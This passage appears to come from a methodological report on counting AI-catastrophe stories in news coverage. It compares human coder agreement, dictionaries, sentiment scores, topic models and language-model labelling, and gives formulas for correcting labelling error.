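Raw agreement can mislead even within one study. For danger, the two annotators agreed more often after the launch than before it, yet kappa fell. Before the launch, they spread their answers fairly evenly over the three choices, so chance alone would have produced 34% agreement. Afterwards, each judged AI to be the source of danger in about two-thirds of the sentences, which raised chance agreement to 49%.

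Those scores cover only the broad question of whether AI was the danger, a defence against it or neither. Ryazanov and colleagues give no agreement score for the narrower types of danger. The annotators' totals for existential risk were close, but they may have picked different sentences.

The alpha of 0.97 in the 27-country study is far higher, but the coders had an easier task. They sorted GPT-4o's short summaries of harms into categories and did not have to read the articles. "AI could wipe out humanity" is easy to classify once it has been extracted from a 1,500-word report on a technology conference. The score also would not reflect any mistakes GPT-4o made in summarising the articles.

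It is also unclear how independently the two coders worked. Allaham and colleagues say that they coded independently but kept revising the new categories. They must have discussed those categories, and they don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after settling their differences.

The overall alpha of 0.97 covers 31 categories, only one of which is existential risk. It isn't a true average of their individual alphas. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) notes of its own coding that an overall alpha can differ from the alphas for individual categories.

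An overall alpha of 0.97 could hide much weaker agreement on existential risk. With the mix of categories that Allaham and colleagues report, that alpha implies roughly 30 disagreements among the 1,060 summaries. If all of them involved existential risk, and each coder had marked 38 summaries as such, the two would have had only 23 in common, and positive agreement would be about 60%. This is very unlikely, since other categories were surely harder to apply, but a separate score for existential risk would rule it out.

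Vicsek and colleagues' students coded whole articles, so their result is the most relevant to ordinary news coverage. But agreement was only "generally" above 0.80, so some variables may have fallen below that. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned the threat to humanity's existence, so the double-coded subset may have contained one or two examples, or none.

### What a careful reader catches

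A reader can tell when an article mentions a danger in order to dismiss it, or repeats hype in order to criticize it. In a 2022 piece quoted by Vicsek and colleagues, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged scientists to "cool the fever-pitch hype" and stop claiming to create "über-intelligence". Counting exciting words would rank this piece among the most enthusiastic in the collection, but Vicsek and colleagues use it as an example of disappointment with AI.

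Irony causes similar trouble. A columnist might mock the fear of machines taking over by writing "Our robot overlords have arrived, and they can't open a PDF" (an invented example). A search for "robot overlords" would count that sentence along with serious warnings.

An article that quotes a warning and then rebuts it counts as catastrophic-risk coverage under the definition used here, because it raises the possibility of catastrophe, but it shouldn't be counted as alarmed. A codebook can include separate questions on whether the article mentions catastrophe, how much space it gives the subject, and whether the writer accepts the warning, rejects it or takes no position.

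The last of those questions would probably get the lowest agreement, because it depends most on interpretation. Ryazanov and colleagues' annotators had similar difficulty with language that describes AI as if it were human. Their kappa for this language was well below their score for danger, which the researchers attributed partly to the annotators' different academic backgrounds. The Swedish coders came from three disciplines, so they may have disagreed for the same reason.

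Ryazanov and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about which dangers to set aside as fictional or AI-written. Of the 200 danger sentences from before ChatGPT's launch, one annotator set aside 16 because the danger was part of a fictional reference or of text that someone had prompted an AI to write, while the other set aside none for that reason.

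## What can word lists, topic models and sentiment scores detect?

Word lists, topic models and sentiment scores can show which subjects dominate AI news and roughly how positive its wording is. They are a poor way to count stories about AI catastrophe, because such stories are rare and share most of their vocabulary with other AI news. Researchers still use these tools because a program can process thousands of articles in minutes. *Riding AI to Utopia or Dystopia?* (2026), for example, applies sentiment scores and topic models to headlines about AI in education, healthcare, robotics and careers.

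### Dictionaries

A dictionary is a list of words or phrases that count as signs of a theme. For catastrophe, the list might include "extinction", "existential threat" and "doomsday". A program flags every article that contains at least one of them.

This dictionary would wrongly flag an article that called ChatGPT an existential threat to Google's search business. It would miss one in which a researcher worried that AI "could slip beyond our control". Adding "control" to the list would catch that article, but also articles about air traffic control and quality control.

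Suppose a dictionary flags 500 articles, 300 of them rightly, and misses 200 others:

- Precision is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.60.
- Recall is 300 ÷ (300 + 200), also 0.60.
- F1 is therefore 0.60 too.

The dictionary's total of 500 catastrophe articles is correct, but only because its 200 false hits cancel out its 200 misses. If a researcher used the flagged articles to study whom journalists quote about extinction, 200 of the 500 would be about something else.

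The errors may not cancel out every year. Suppose there were 100 catastrophe articles the year before, and the dictionary found 60 of them and wrongly flagged 20 others. Its count would rise from 80 to 500, more than sixfold, while the true number rose fivefold, from 100 to 500. Something like this could have happened in 2023, when journalists wrote a lot about which companies ChatGPT might destroy.

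Precision is fairly easy to check, because a researcher only has to read some of the flagged articles. Horváthová's search of British newspapers for words like "extinction" and "doomsday" had a precision of only about 46%. Recall is much harder to check, because the missed articles are scattered among all those the dictionary didn't flag. If a dictionary flagged 500 of 10,000 articles and missed 200 relevant ones, someone who read 250 of the remaining 9,500 would expect to find about five of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

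### A dictionary finds only what it lists

Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, found that 47% of articles focused on AI mentioned a risk. The articles came from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between 2010 and 2021. Nguyen drew up lists of signal words, such as "fake news" and "racism", from earlier research and a close reading of some of the articles. These are the four categories and their shares of the AI articles:

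| Risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Data bias | 20.4% |
| Surveillance | 20.0% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | 17.3% |
| Information disorder, such as fake news | 8.3% |

Extinction isn't one of the categories, so we can't conclude anything about it from these figures. Some of the other 53% of articles may also have mentioned risks. A report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI would count as risk-free unless it used a word from one of the lists. Nguyen acknowledges that the dictionary contains only indicators that came up in the close reading.

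The 47% also includes some false hits. Nguyen estimates that the signal word had no direct connection to AI or big data in about 15% of cases. If that means 15% of the flagged articles, the true share for these four risks is closer to 40%.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, had already looked for the same four risks in 3,098 AI articles from the same four outlets. They found at least one in 54.9% of the articles. (They give the number as 1,761, but 54.9% of 3,098 is 1,701, so one of the figures is probably a typo.)

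They found that data bias was the most common of the four risks in articles about AI weapons, appearing in 55.5% of them, twice the share for cybercrime and cyberwar. Some of these articles may have discussed racial bias in military software. But "discrimination" was one of the signal words for bias, and in the laws of war it can mean telling soldiers from civilians. An article about whether a drone is capable of discrimination in that sense could easily have been wrongly counted as covering data bias.

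Both studies report good agreement between the program and human coders, with alphas of 0.80 and 0.82. But the coders checked for the same four risks as the program, so the alphas don't show what the lists left out.

### How a sentence gets a sentiment score

The simplest sentiment programs also use a word list. Each word on the list has a score, and the program adds up the scores in a sentence, often dividing the total by the number of words. Suppose the list gives "warn" and "sues" −2 each, "advanced" +1, and every other word in these invented headlines zero:

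| Headline | Total | Score per word |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists warn that AI could end humanity | −2 | −0.29 |
| Novelist sues AI company over chatbot's training | −2 | −0.29 |
| Advanced AI could slip beyond our control | +1 | +0.14 |

The extinction warning and the lawsuit get the same score, and the headline about losing control scores as mildly positive. A longer word list would probably correct the headline's score, but it still wouldn't reliably separate the warning from the lawsuit.

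More advanced programs take account of context. Google's sentiment tool, for example, uses a neural network to give each article a score for its overall tone and a magnitude for the amount of emotion in it. An article that balances exciting plans against a warning of extinction may have a score near zero, like an unemotional report on server prices, but a much higher magnitude. An article that warned about copyright instead could get the same two numbers.

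Results can also vary widely from one tool to another. *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Rana, Roemer and colleagues, 2024) used a word list called NRC to score 2,240 articles about AI and algorithms from three German newspapers, including the tabloid Bild, and classed about 86% of them as positive. The paper also cites a blog analysis of the German press that found 35% of articles were positive in 2021, and an industry association's finding that positive and negative articles were roughly balanced between 2019 and 2022.

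The newspapers and years differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Rana and colleagues classed only about 1.5% of the articles as neutral, so an article evidently counted as positive even if its average score was just above zero. A general-purpose word list may also score "intelligence" as positive, so every mention of artificial intelligence would raise an article's score. However, the researchers each read ten articles and nearly always agreed with the program's classifications.

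*An Alien in the Newsroom* raises a more basic objection to sorting AI news into positive and negative. It argues that the difference between sober and exaggerated coverage matters more, whether the exaggeration is hopeful or fearful. An article promising that superintelligence will soon cure every disease would score as very positive. But it assumes, as many warnings of extinction do, that AI will become enormously powerful, so it might worry a reader more than a negative article about a faulty chatbot would.

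### Was AI news becoming more negative before 2022?

Two studies of the period before ChatGPT seem to disagree about tone. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested what they called the "Terminator Syndrome", the belief that hostile coverage with images from the *Terminator* films caused public worry about AI. They scored news from 1956 to 2018 with Google's sentiment tool and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. Nguyen and Hekman, by contrast, found that AI news became more critical over the 2010s.

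| | Garvey and Maskal | Nguyen and Hekman |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1956 to 2018 | January 2010 to May 2021 |
| Sources | The New York Times, Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC and others | The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo |
| Tool | Google's neural network | Latent Semantic Scaling |
| What it tests | Whether coverage was negative | Whether coverage became more negative |

The last row goes a long way towards resolving the conflict, because coverage can become more negative and still be positive.

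Nguyen and Hekman's tool, Latent Semantic Scaling, is also better suited to measuring change than to deciding whether coverage is positive. It starts with a short list of clearly positive and negative words, estimates how close other words are to them in meaning from how the articles use them, and then scores each article from its words. The four outlets' averages ranged from −0.15 for The New York Times to 0.32 for Gizmodo, and the typical spread between articles was about 1. Averages so close to zero suggest that the scores are relative to the collection as a whole. If so, the −0.15 means that The New York Times's AI coverage was slightly more negative than the other outlets', but not necessarily negative in itself.

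The periods the studies cover also matter. Garvey and Maskal's data end in 2018, but Nguyen and Hekman's extend more than two years further, into a period when governments were paying closer attention to AI. Nguyen and Hekman's "governance" group grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Articles about regulation tend to mention the problems it is supposed to solve, so the average tone could have fallen because journalists wrote more about regulation, even if their tone on each subject stayed the same.

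The choice of outlets may explain some of the difference, since news agencies and a business channel probably write about AI differently from The Guardian. It can't explain all of it, because both studies include The New York Times. A quirk of Google's software can't explain the favourable result either, because Fast and Horvitz also found more optimism than pessimism when they had people rate The New York Times's AI coverage up to 2016.

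The decline in tone may not have been specific to AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines on all subjects in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and that a growing share expressed fear. The think tank ITIF (2017) reported that technology news had also become gradually more pessimistic over the previous 20 years, after largely favourable coverage in the 1980s and early 1990s. Nguyen and Hekman don't compare AI articles with other news, so we can't tell how much of the decline they found is part of this wider change.

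Researchers could test whether the change was specific to AI for some of those years. The GDELT Project has published sentiment scores from Google's tool for more than 103 million English-language news articles from July 2016 to October 2019. If scores for AI articles fell faster than scores for other articles from the same outlets, that would be good evidence of a change specific to AI.

Garvey and Maskal are probably right that AI news was not negative on average, and Nguyen and Hekman are probably right that it became more critical in the outlets they studied. Neither result shows how much coverage was about catastrophe. The increase in criticism could have come entirely from articles about privacy and biased algorithms, which the risk dictionary was built to find.

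### Fear in 67,091 headlines

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, tried to measure fear itself. A preprint of the study, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), gives the results of running four sentiment tools on the same 67,091 headlines from November 2020 to February 2024:

| Tool | Possible results | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | −1 to 1 | Average 0.175 |
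| AFINN | Sum of word scores from −5 to 5 | Average 0.346 |
| TextBlob | −1 to 1 | Average −0.040 |
| FLAIR | Positive or negative | 60% positive, 40% negative |

Two of the tools gave headlines a slightly positive average score, and a third gave them a slightly negative one. The study's widely repeated figure of 39.7% negative headlines comes from FLAIR, which had no neutral category. It would have to classify even an invented headline like "Tech firm opens AI office in Toronto" as positive or negative, so the figure isn't comparable with results from studies that allow neutral articles.

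The researchers also labelled 12,000 headlines by hand and judged 1,284 (10.7%) to be fear-inducing. These labels are better evidence than the sentiment scores, but the category covers worry and concern as well as fear. It includes a headline about OpenAI using Microsoft's money to try to build AI as smart as humans, which some readers would consider good news.

They then trained several programs to recognise the fear-inducing headlines. One of the best, a logistic regression model, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84. But they had balanced the data so that half the headlines were fear-inducing, compared with only about one in nine in the original sample.

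If the model read 10,000 ordinary AI headlines, of which 1,070 were fear-inducing, it would find about 900 of the 1,070 at the error rates in the test. It would also wrongly flag 18% of the other 8,930, or about 1,620. Precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.36, and the model would label a quarter of all the headlines fear-inducing. The language model Llama 2 wrongly flagged fewer headlines, but its precision would still fall from 0.93 to about 0.60. The problem would be worse for extinction, which is much rarer than fear in general.

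The preprint calls the level of negativity in the headlines "unreasonable" and compares AI to a mathematics textbook that is dangerous only if people misuse it. Its data can't support that judgement. All the headlines are about AI, so they don't show whether AI news is more frightening than other news, let alone whether the fear is justified. The abstract of the published version is more careful and reports a "persistent presence" of negative and fearful language.

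### Topic models

A topic model sorts texts by the words they share, without a list of categories. The classic version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. For an article *d* and a word *w*:

P(*w* in *d*) = Σ P(topic *k* in *d*) × P(*w* in topic *k*)

The sum runs over all the topics. The program starts with random guesses and adjusts the probabilities until they fit the articles as well as possible, so words that often appear together end up in the same topic. Researchers then name each topic after looking at its most probable words, usually along with some of the articles.

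Researchers who use topic models have to choose the number of topics. Nguyen tried every number from 2 to 20 and picked 12, which had the highest coherence score, a measure of how well the main words in each topic go together. Topics are easier to name when the score is high, but a high score doesn't mean the model has found every important subject.

None of Nguyen's 12 topics is about catastrophe but, as with Shen's topics in The Wall Street Journal, the articles may still have discussed it. Data bias has no topic of its own either, even though the dictionary found it in a fifth of the AI articles.

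BERTopic, a newer method, uses a language model to take account of context. It usually has four steps:

1. **Embed.** The language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. **Reduce.** Another algorithm shortens the lists while keeping similar texts close together.
3. **Cluster.** A third algorithm groups texts that are close together.
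4. **Label.** The program finds words that are common in one cluster but rare in the others.

For the last step, a word's weight is roughly its count in the cluster × ln(1 + *A* ÷ its count in all clusters), where *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose *A* is 10,000 and one cluster contains reports on Senate hearings about AI, including a few on extinction:

| Word | Count in this cluster | Count in all clusters | Weight |
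|---|---|---|---|
| senate | 60 | 100 | 277 |
| AI | 300 | 30,000 | 86 |
| extinction | 8 | 20 | 50 |

"Extinction" gets the largest boost for being rare elsewhere, but it appears too seldom to score as high as "senate", or probably "committee" and "regulation". A researcher who looked at the top ten words would reasonably call the cluster "regulation", and its total would not show which stories were about extinction. Xian and colleagues may have counted an article headlined "How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?" under their regulation topic in the same way.

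Extinction can also get mixed up with other subjects. Nguyen and Hekman used a simpler clustering method that put each article in only one of 14 groups. The largest, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles, and its most characteristic words included "robot", "fiction", "book" and "novel". An article about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could easily have been grouped with the film and book reviews there. The words for the "A.I. Weapons" group included "letter", "ban" and "lethal", which suggests it contained reports on the open letters against autonomous weapons. Some of those reports also mentioned Elon Musk's fears about superintelligence, but the method could not put them in a second group.

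Using more topics can help. In the preprint on fear in headlines, the researchers divided their collection into 189 topics and sorted these into five categories. But one category, "AI's Impending Dangers", includes AI-generated child sexual abuse material as well as the risks of emerging technology, so despite its name, it doesn't measure coverage of catastrophe.

### Korean news and its readers

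Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used BERTopic to compare what journalists and readers discussed. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI from the South Korean portal Naver, published between January 2023 and June 2024, and 68,393 of the most popular comments on them. They split the articles into sentences but kept each comment whole.

The largest topics in the news were about business, including robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. Readers discussed short selling and smartphones, but also video game regulation and losses from cryptocurrency. Topic models can identify subjects like these well because the subjects are common and have distinctive vocabularies.

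The model did less well with a reader's comment that called ChatGPT a human-made disaster and compared it to *Terminator*, describing "a terrible world where machines overpower humans and keep them as servants". The model assigned the comment to the topic "cryptocurrencies and damages", perhaps because other comments there used words like "disaster". Anyone looking for fears of an AI takeover would have no reason to search that topic.

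Kim and Jung then compared the topics with 22 risks of generative AI from earlier research. They turned the topics and the definitions of the risks into lists of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) ÷ (‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖)

Here *A* and *B* are the two lists, *A* · *B* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖*A*‖ and ‖*B*‖ are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Cybersecurity had the highest similarity for news, at 0.576, and misuse had the highest for comments, at 0.507. Kim and Jung conclude that the media and the public see the risks differently.

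The similarity scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because they measure how closely a topic resembles the definition of a risk, not how many people mention the risk or worry about it. An advertisement for AI security software might closely resemble the definition of cybersecurity risk. News articles also had higher average similarity scores (0.280 compared with 0.212), possibly just because journalists write more like the academics who defined the risks than commenters do.

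The printed definition of "misuse" begins with cheating and plagiarism but then repeats the whole definition of "digital divide", which is about unequal access to AI. If the program used that text, it could have counted comments about people who can't afford AI as misuse, which would have helped make misuse the readers' top risk.

Extinction isn't among the 22 risks. The nearest is "governance", whose definition mentions problems with human control over AI but also covers fragmented data and public trust. It ranked fourth for news (similarity 0.510) and third for comments (0.492), but we can't tell from those numbers whether anyone was writing about machines escaping human control.

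## Can language models code AI risk news accurately?

When the categories are clear, language models code text about as consistently as people with little training. Mentions of extinction are harder to count because they are rare, so even a low rate of false positives can inflate the total and make a trend look weaker. Researchers can correct much of this error by hand-coding a random sample. Allaham and colleagues coded such a sample for their 27-country study but didn't use it to adjust their totals.

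### From article to category

In both of their studies, Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the articles for effects of AI, summarise each harm in a sentence, and sort the summaries into categories. They told the model not to make up details or draw conclusions, and to give each summary exactly one category.

To check the filter, one researcher read 300 articles and found an effect of AI in 77% of them. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.82 against those labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each answer, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. A program that always answered yes would be right about 77% of the articles but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

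To check GPT-4o's summaries in the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues compared its lists of harms for 50 articles with the articles themselves and were satisfied with 48. The model had missed the harms in one of the other two articles and listed a harm with no direct link to an AI system in the other. The 27-country paper reports no such check.

An article missed at the first or second step can't be recovered at the third, so the misses add up. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of the articles about extinction, the summaries mention the danger in 95% of those, and the last step labels 95% of those summaries correctly. The whole process then finds 81% of the articles about extinction. The published recall of 0.95 for existential risk covers only the last step.

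### Why did one study score 0.60 and the other 0.90?

GPT-4o's macro F1 for the last step was 0.60 in the 27-country study and 0.90 in the six-country study. Both studies used the same model and the same kind of text, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in their categories.

The first study gave GPT-4o 32 labels, which the researchers merged into 13 groups for scoring. Several labels overlap. For example, a summary saying that hiring software rejects women and that nobody is accountable for it could count as discrimination, an ethical problem or a governance failure. The second study scored only the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which leaves fewer ways to confuse one category with another.

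These are the first study's results for the six categories in its main analysis and two others. The last column is recall divided by precision, times 100.

| Category | Test items | Precision | Recall | Labels per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 38 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 127 |
| Content safety | 37 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 121 |
| Societal | 299 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 119 |
| Cognitive | 57 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 118 |
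| Legal and rights-related | 170 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 115 |
| Environmental | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Concentration of power | 22 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 63 |
| No impact | 97 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 6 |

GPT-4o had trouble with many of the categories. The "no impact" row is part of the reason the average is low, but leaving out the last two rows would raise the macro F1 only to 0.66.

Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70. That rule tends to keep categories that the model assigns too often, and GPT-4o overcounted five of the six, existential risk most of all. Some of the surplus must come from the roughly 92 "no impact" summaries that it put in other categories. The model also undercounted concentration of power, so its labels would overstate the ratio of existential risk to concentration of power by a factor of about two.

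GPT-4o's answer differed from the human label on about 380 of the 1,060 summaries, but not all of these were clear mistakes. Allaham and colleagues judged its answer wrong and irrelevant in only 155 cases. They presumably knew the model's answers when they judged them, which may have made those answers seem more reasonable.

The second study's broad safety category covers both human extinction and unreliable chatbots, so GPT-4o could apply it perfectly without distinguishing between them. The higher score therefore doesn't make this study more informative than the first about catastrophe coverage.

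### What is behind the perfect score?

GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 on the category "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The test had 300 summaries, but Allaham and colleagues don't say how many belonged to each category. This category makes up about 13% of all category mentions in their articles, so probably about 40 of the test summaries belonged to it.

Getting 40 out of 40 right is a good result, though a model with a true recall of 93% would do the same about one time in 20. There is much less evidence on extinction. If extinction was as common as in the hand-coded sample from the 27-country study, only about 11 of the 300 summaries were about it. A model that normally finds three-quarters of such cases could get all 11 right by luck.

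It is also unclear what instructions the model received. According to the paper, GPT-4o chose among the MIT repository's subcategories, but the prompt in the appendix is the 32-category one from the other study. The researchers probably printed the wrong prompt, since its list doesn't match the seven categories. Other teams would have to write their own prompt to repeat the test.

### The Swedish trial

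In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried using Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, to label risks in the newspaper opinion pieces they were studying. They found its labels "not reliable" and used human coders instead. They mention the trial only in a footnote and don't report a score, the prompt or the model version.

Gemma's task was harder than GPT-4o's because the labels depended on a whole article's argument rather than a one-sentence summary. The team also didn't measure agreement among its own coders, so Gemma may have done poorly on articles that people would have disagreed about too.

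Bruinsma and colleagues argue that language models answer factual questions inconsistently, that invalid arguments can mislead them, and that they tend not to understand the concepts behind a text. Their paper dates from September 2024, and later tests are more encouraging.

### What newer models can do

Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, tested language models on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers wrote a codebook with seven frames and coded 100 articles, discussed their disagreements, and coded them again. The table gives Cohen's kappa, measured against one researcher's final labels for Claude Sonnet 4 and between the two researchers for the human rounds:

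| Frame | Share of articles | Humans, first round | Humans, second round | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Average of all seven frames | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

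Claude did slightly better than the humans did on their first attempt and clearly worse than they did on their second, when they had the advantage of having discussed the cases with each other. The smaller open models produced many false positives.

Claude did best on two of the rarest frames, apparently because they are concrete. It is easier to tell whether an article discusses the name "monkeypox" than whether it debates the right level of preparedness. For AI news, this suggests that models should recognise a plain statement about human extinction more reliably than a vague worry about losing control. However, *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports that models detected common frames more consistently than rare ones, and that having few examples of a rare frame particularly reduced recall.

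*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text presents climate change as a security issue, and drew 100 texts for each question. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, coded the texts using the same written rules as the researchers.

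On the seven questions where the humans agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the humans' average alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the humans did.

Being "as good as humans" is a modest standard here, because the three researchers had no training or practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably agree more. The comparison also can't show whether the newest models are better than people, because the models are scored against the human answers.

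The wording of the coding rules mattered more than which recent model was used. For one question, about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions, so the ability to follow a long, detailed codebook may be one of the more useful improvements in newer models. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which used language models to code conversations, also attributes the improvement it found to the codebook rather than to the models' general competence.

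Newer models also look promising for coding the sentence-level frames that Ryazanov and colleagues counted. *FrameBench* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which type of situation a verb evokes in different sentences, and several leading models matched or beat the human reference score. That score came from the same people whose answers decided which questions stayed in the test, so it isn't an independent measure of human ability.

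Language models can still overcount danger. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, had three models label French headlines and took the majority answer. One of the labels was "threat framing", wording that presents someone or something as a danger or crisis. Two people outside the project coded 499 of the headlines without seeing the models' answers. The models caught 86% of the headlines that the people labeled as threat framing, but the people agreed with only 42% of the models' threat labels. The models therefore applied the label about twice as often as the people did.

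A majority vote among three models removes mistakes that only one of them makes. As Sobhy acknowledges, it can't remove mistakes that all three share, which are likely when the models were trained on similar texts. For example, if all three code every headline containing the word "risk" as threatening, they will unanimously miscode the ones that aren't.

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so today's best models may well do better. But none of the tests covers AI catastrophe, and the main published check on that is still the 38 existential harms in the 27-country study.

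### Correcting the count

If researchers know a model's error rates, they can work back from its count to the true one. The model's measured share has two parts, the real cases it finds and the false alarms among everything else:

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false positive rate is the proportion of articles *not* about catastrophe that the model wrongly flags. Rearranging gives the correction:

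true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 3%, and it labels 7% of AI articles as catastrophic. The true share is (0.07 − 0.03) ÷ (0.75 − 0.03), or about 5.6%.

The correction matters even more for trends. With the same error rates, if the share of articles about catastrophe rises from 1% in one year to 6% in another, the measured share rises from 3.7% to 7.3%. The true share grows sixfold, but the measured share only roughly doubles, because false alarms make up most of the first year's count.

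The formula is very sensitive to the false positive rate when a subject is rare. In the example with a measured share of 7%, a false positive rate of 2% would give a true share of 6.8%, and a rate of 4% would give 4.2%. Researchers who have checked only a few hundred articles can easily misjudge the false positive rate by a percentage point.

Allaham and colleagues report enough data to try the correction. In their test, GPT-4o identified 36 of the 38 existential harms and wrongly labeled about 12 of the other 1,022 harms as existential, a false positive rate of 1.2%. It classified 3.45% of all the harms in the study as existential, and correcting for these errors lowers that share to about 2.4%.

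### Combining human and machine labels

Another approach is to let the model label everything, have people code a random sample, and use the sample to adjust the total:

corrected share = model's share in the whole collection + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 7% of 10,000 articles as catastrophic, and a researcher reads 500 of them at random. The model flagged 35 of the 500. The researcher finds that 14 of these are false alarms and that the model missed 7 others, so the true number is 28. The researcher's share is 1.4 percentage points below the model's, and subtracting that difference from the model's 7% gives a corrected share of 5.6% for all 10,000 articles.

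The sample comes from the collection itself, so researchers don't have to assume that the model's errors are the same in every collection. The method also gives a margin of error, here about ±1.8 points.

That margin is disappointing for 10,000 labelled articles. The 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of ±2.0 points. A model that makes this many mistakes adds little to a hand-coded sample, at least with the simplest version of the method.

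A more accurate model narrows the margin of error more. In the 27-country study, the hand-coded sample alone gives an existential share of 3.6%, with a margin of about 1.1 percentage points. Combining it with GPT-4o's labels for all 47,731 harms gives 2.5%, with a margin of about 0.7 points. The second estimate is close to the first correction, and both suggest that the published 3.45% is too high.

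The correction also affects the study's better-known finding that 7.2% of articles reporting a harm mention existential risk. If the true share is 2.5%, GPT-4o labelled roughly 450 too many harms as existential. If each of these was in an article with no real existential harm, the share of articles falls to about 4.5%. If they were all in articles that mentioned existential risk elsewhere, it stays at 7.2%. The true figure is probably in between.

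More advanced versions of the method let researchers sample some kinds of articles at higher rates than others, so they can concentrate on articles where mistakes are likely. Every article must have some chance of selection, and researchers weight each human correction by the inverse of that chance. For example, a correction to an article with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times.

Nakamura and colleagues apply the same idea to texts that have no single right answer. Suppose 300 of 10,000 articles are clearly about catastrophe, and reasonable coders could disagree about another 150. They would report a range from 3%, if none of the 150 count, to 4.5%, if all of them do. To find the ambiguous texts cheaply, they run several models and look for disagreement. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, their measure of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the models agree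 and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the questions where humans agreed more, this measure averaged 0.075 for texts the three human coders agreed on and 0.25 for texts that divided them. People then check a random sample, because models can agree on a wrong answer.

Skipping such checks is risky. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that labelling errors by even the best models tested would lead a researcher to a wrong statistical conclusion about a third of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and frames with some set-ups. Good accuracy scores and careful prompting didn't prevent wrong conclusions. The paper also compared 21 ways of adding human labels and statistical corrections, and using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the risk to about 20%. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but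 a small error can still reverse a small difference between two newspapers.

### Prompts and model updates

Someone who tries enough prompts and models can often get the result they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that, using only the models and prompts it tested, a researcher could produce a false finding for 94.4% of the comparisons in which there was no real difference, and could make a real effect disappear in 98.1% of cases. This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who expects a surge in extinction stories might keep adjusting the prompt until one appears. Writing down the prompt and the model before looking at the results would help prevent this.

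For most of the models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, small changes to the prompt altered the answers significantly more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed about. In AI news, these borderline texts probably include vague warnings and articles that mention extinction in order to dismiss it. Asking a model for articles that "mention" catastrophe will therefore give a different count from asking for articles that "warn of" it.

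Some methods also require researchers to choose a cut-off score for flagging headlines. Sobhy used the models' labels to train a smaller program, which scored each of 902,111 headlines for each kind of wording. The usual cut-offs made charged language look too common, so Sobhy raised the one for threat framing to 0.84. At that level, 72% of the headlines the program flagged in a separate set matched the models' labels. Because this check relied on those labels, it couldn't correct for the models' own tendency to label headlines as threatening.

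Updating the model during a study can create a false trend. Suppose 3% of AI news articles are about catastrophe in each of two years. A team labels the first year's articles with a model that has a false positive rate of 1%, then labels the second year's with a newer version that has a rate of 3%. If recall is 75% for both versions, the measured share rises from 3.2% to 5.2%.

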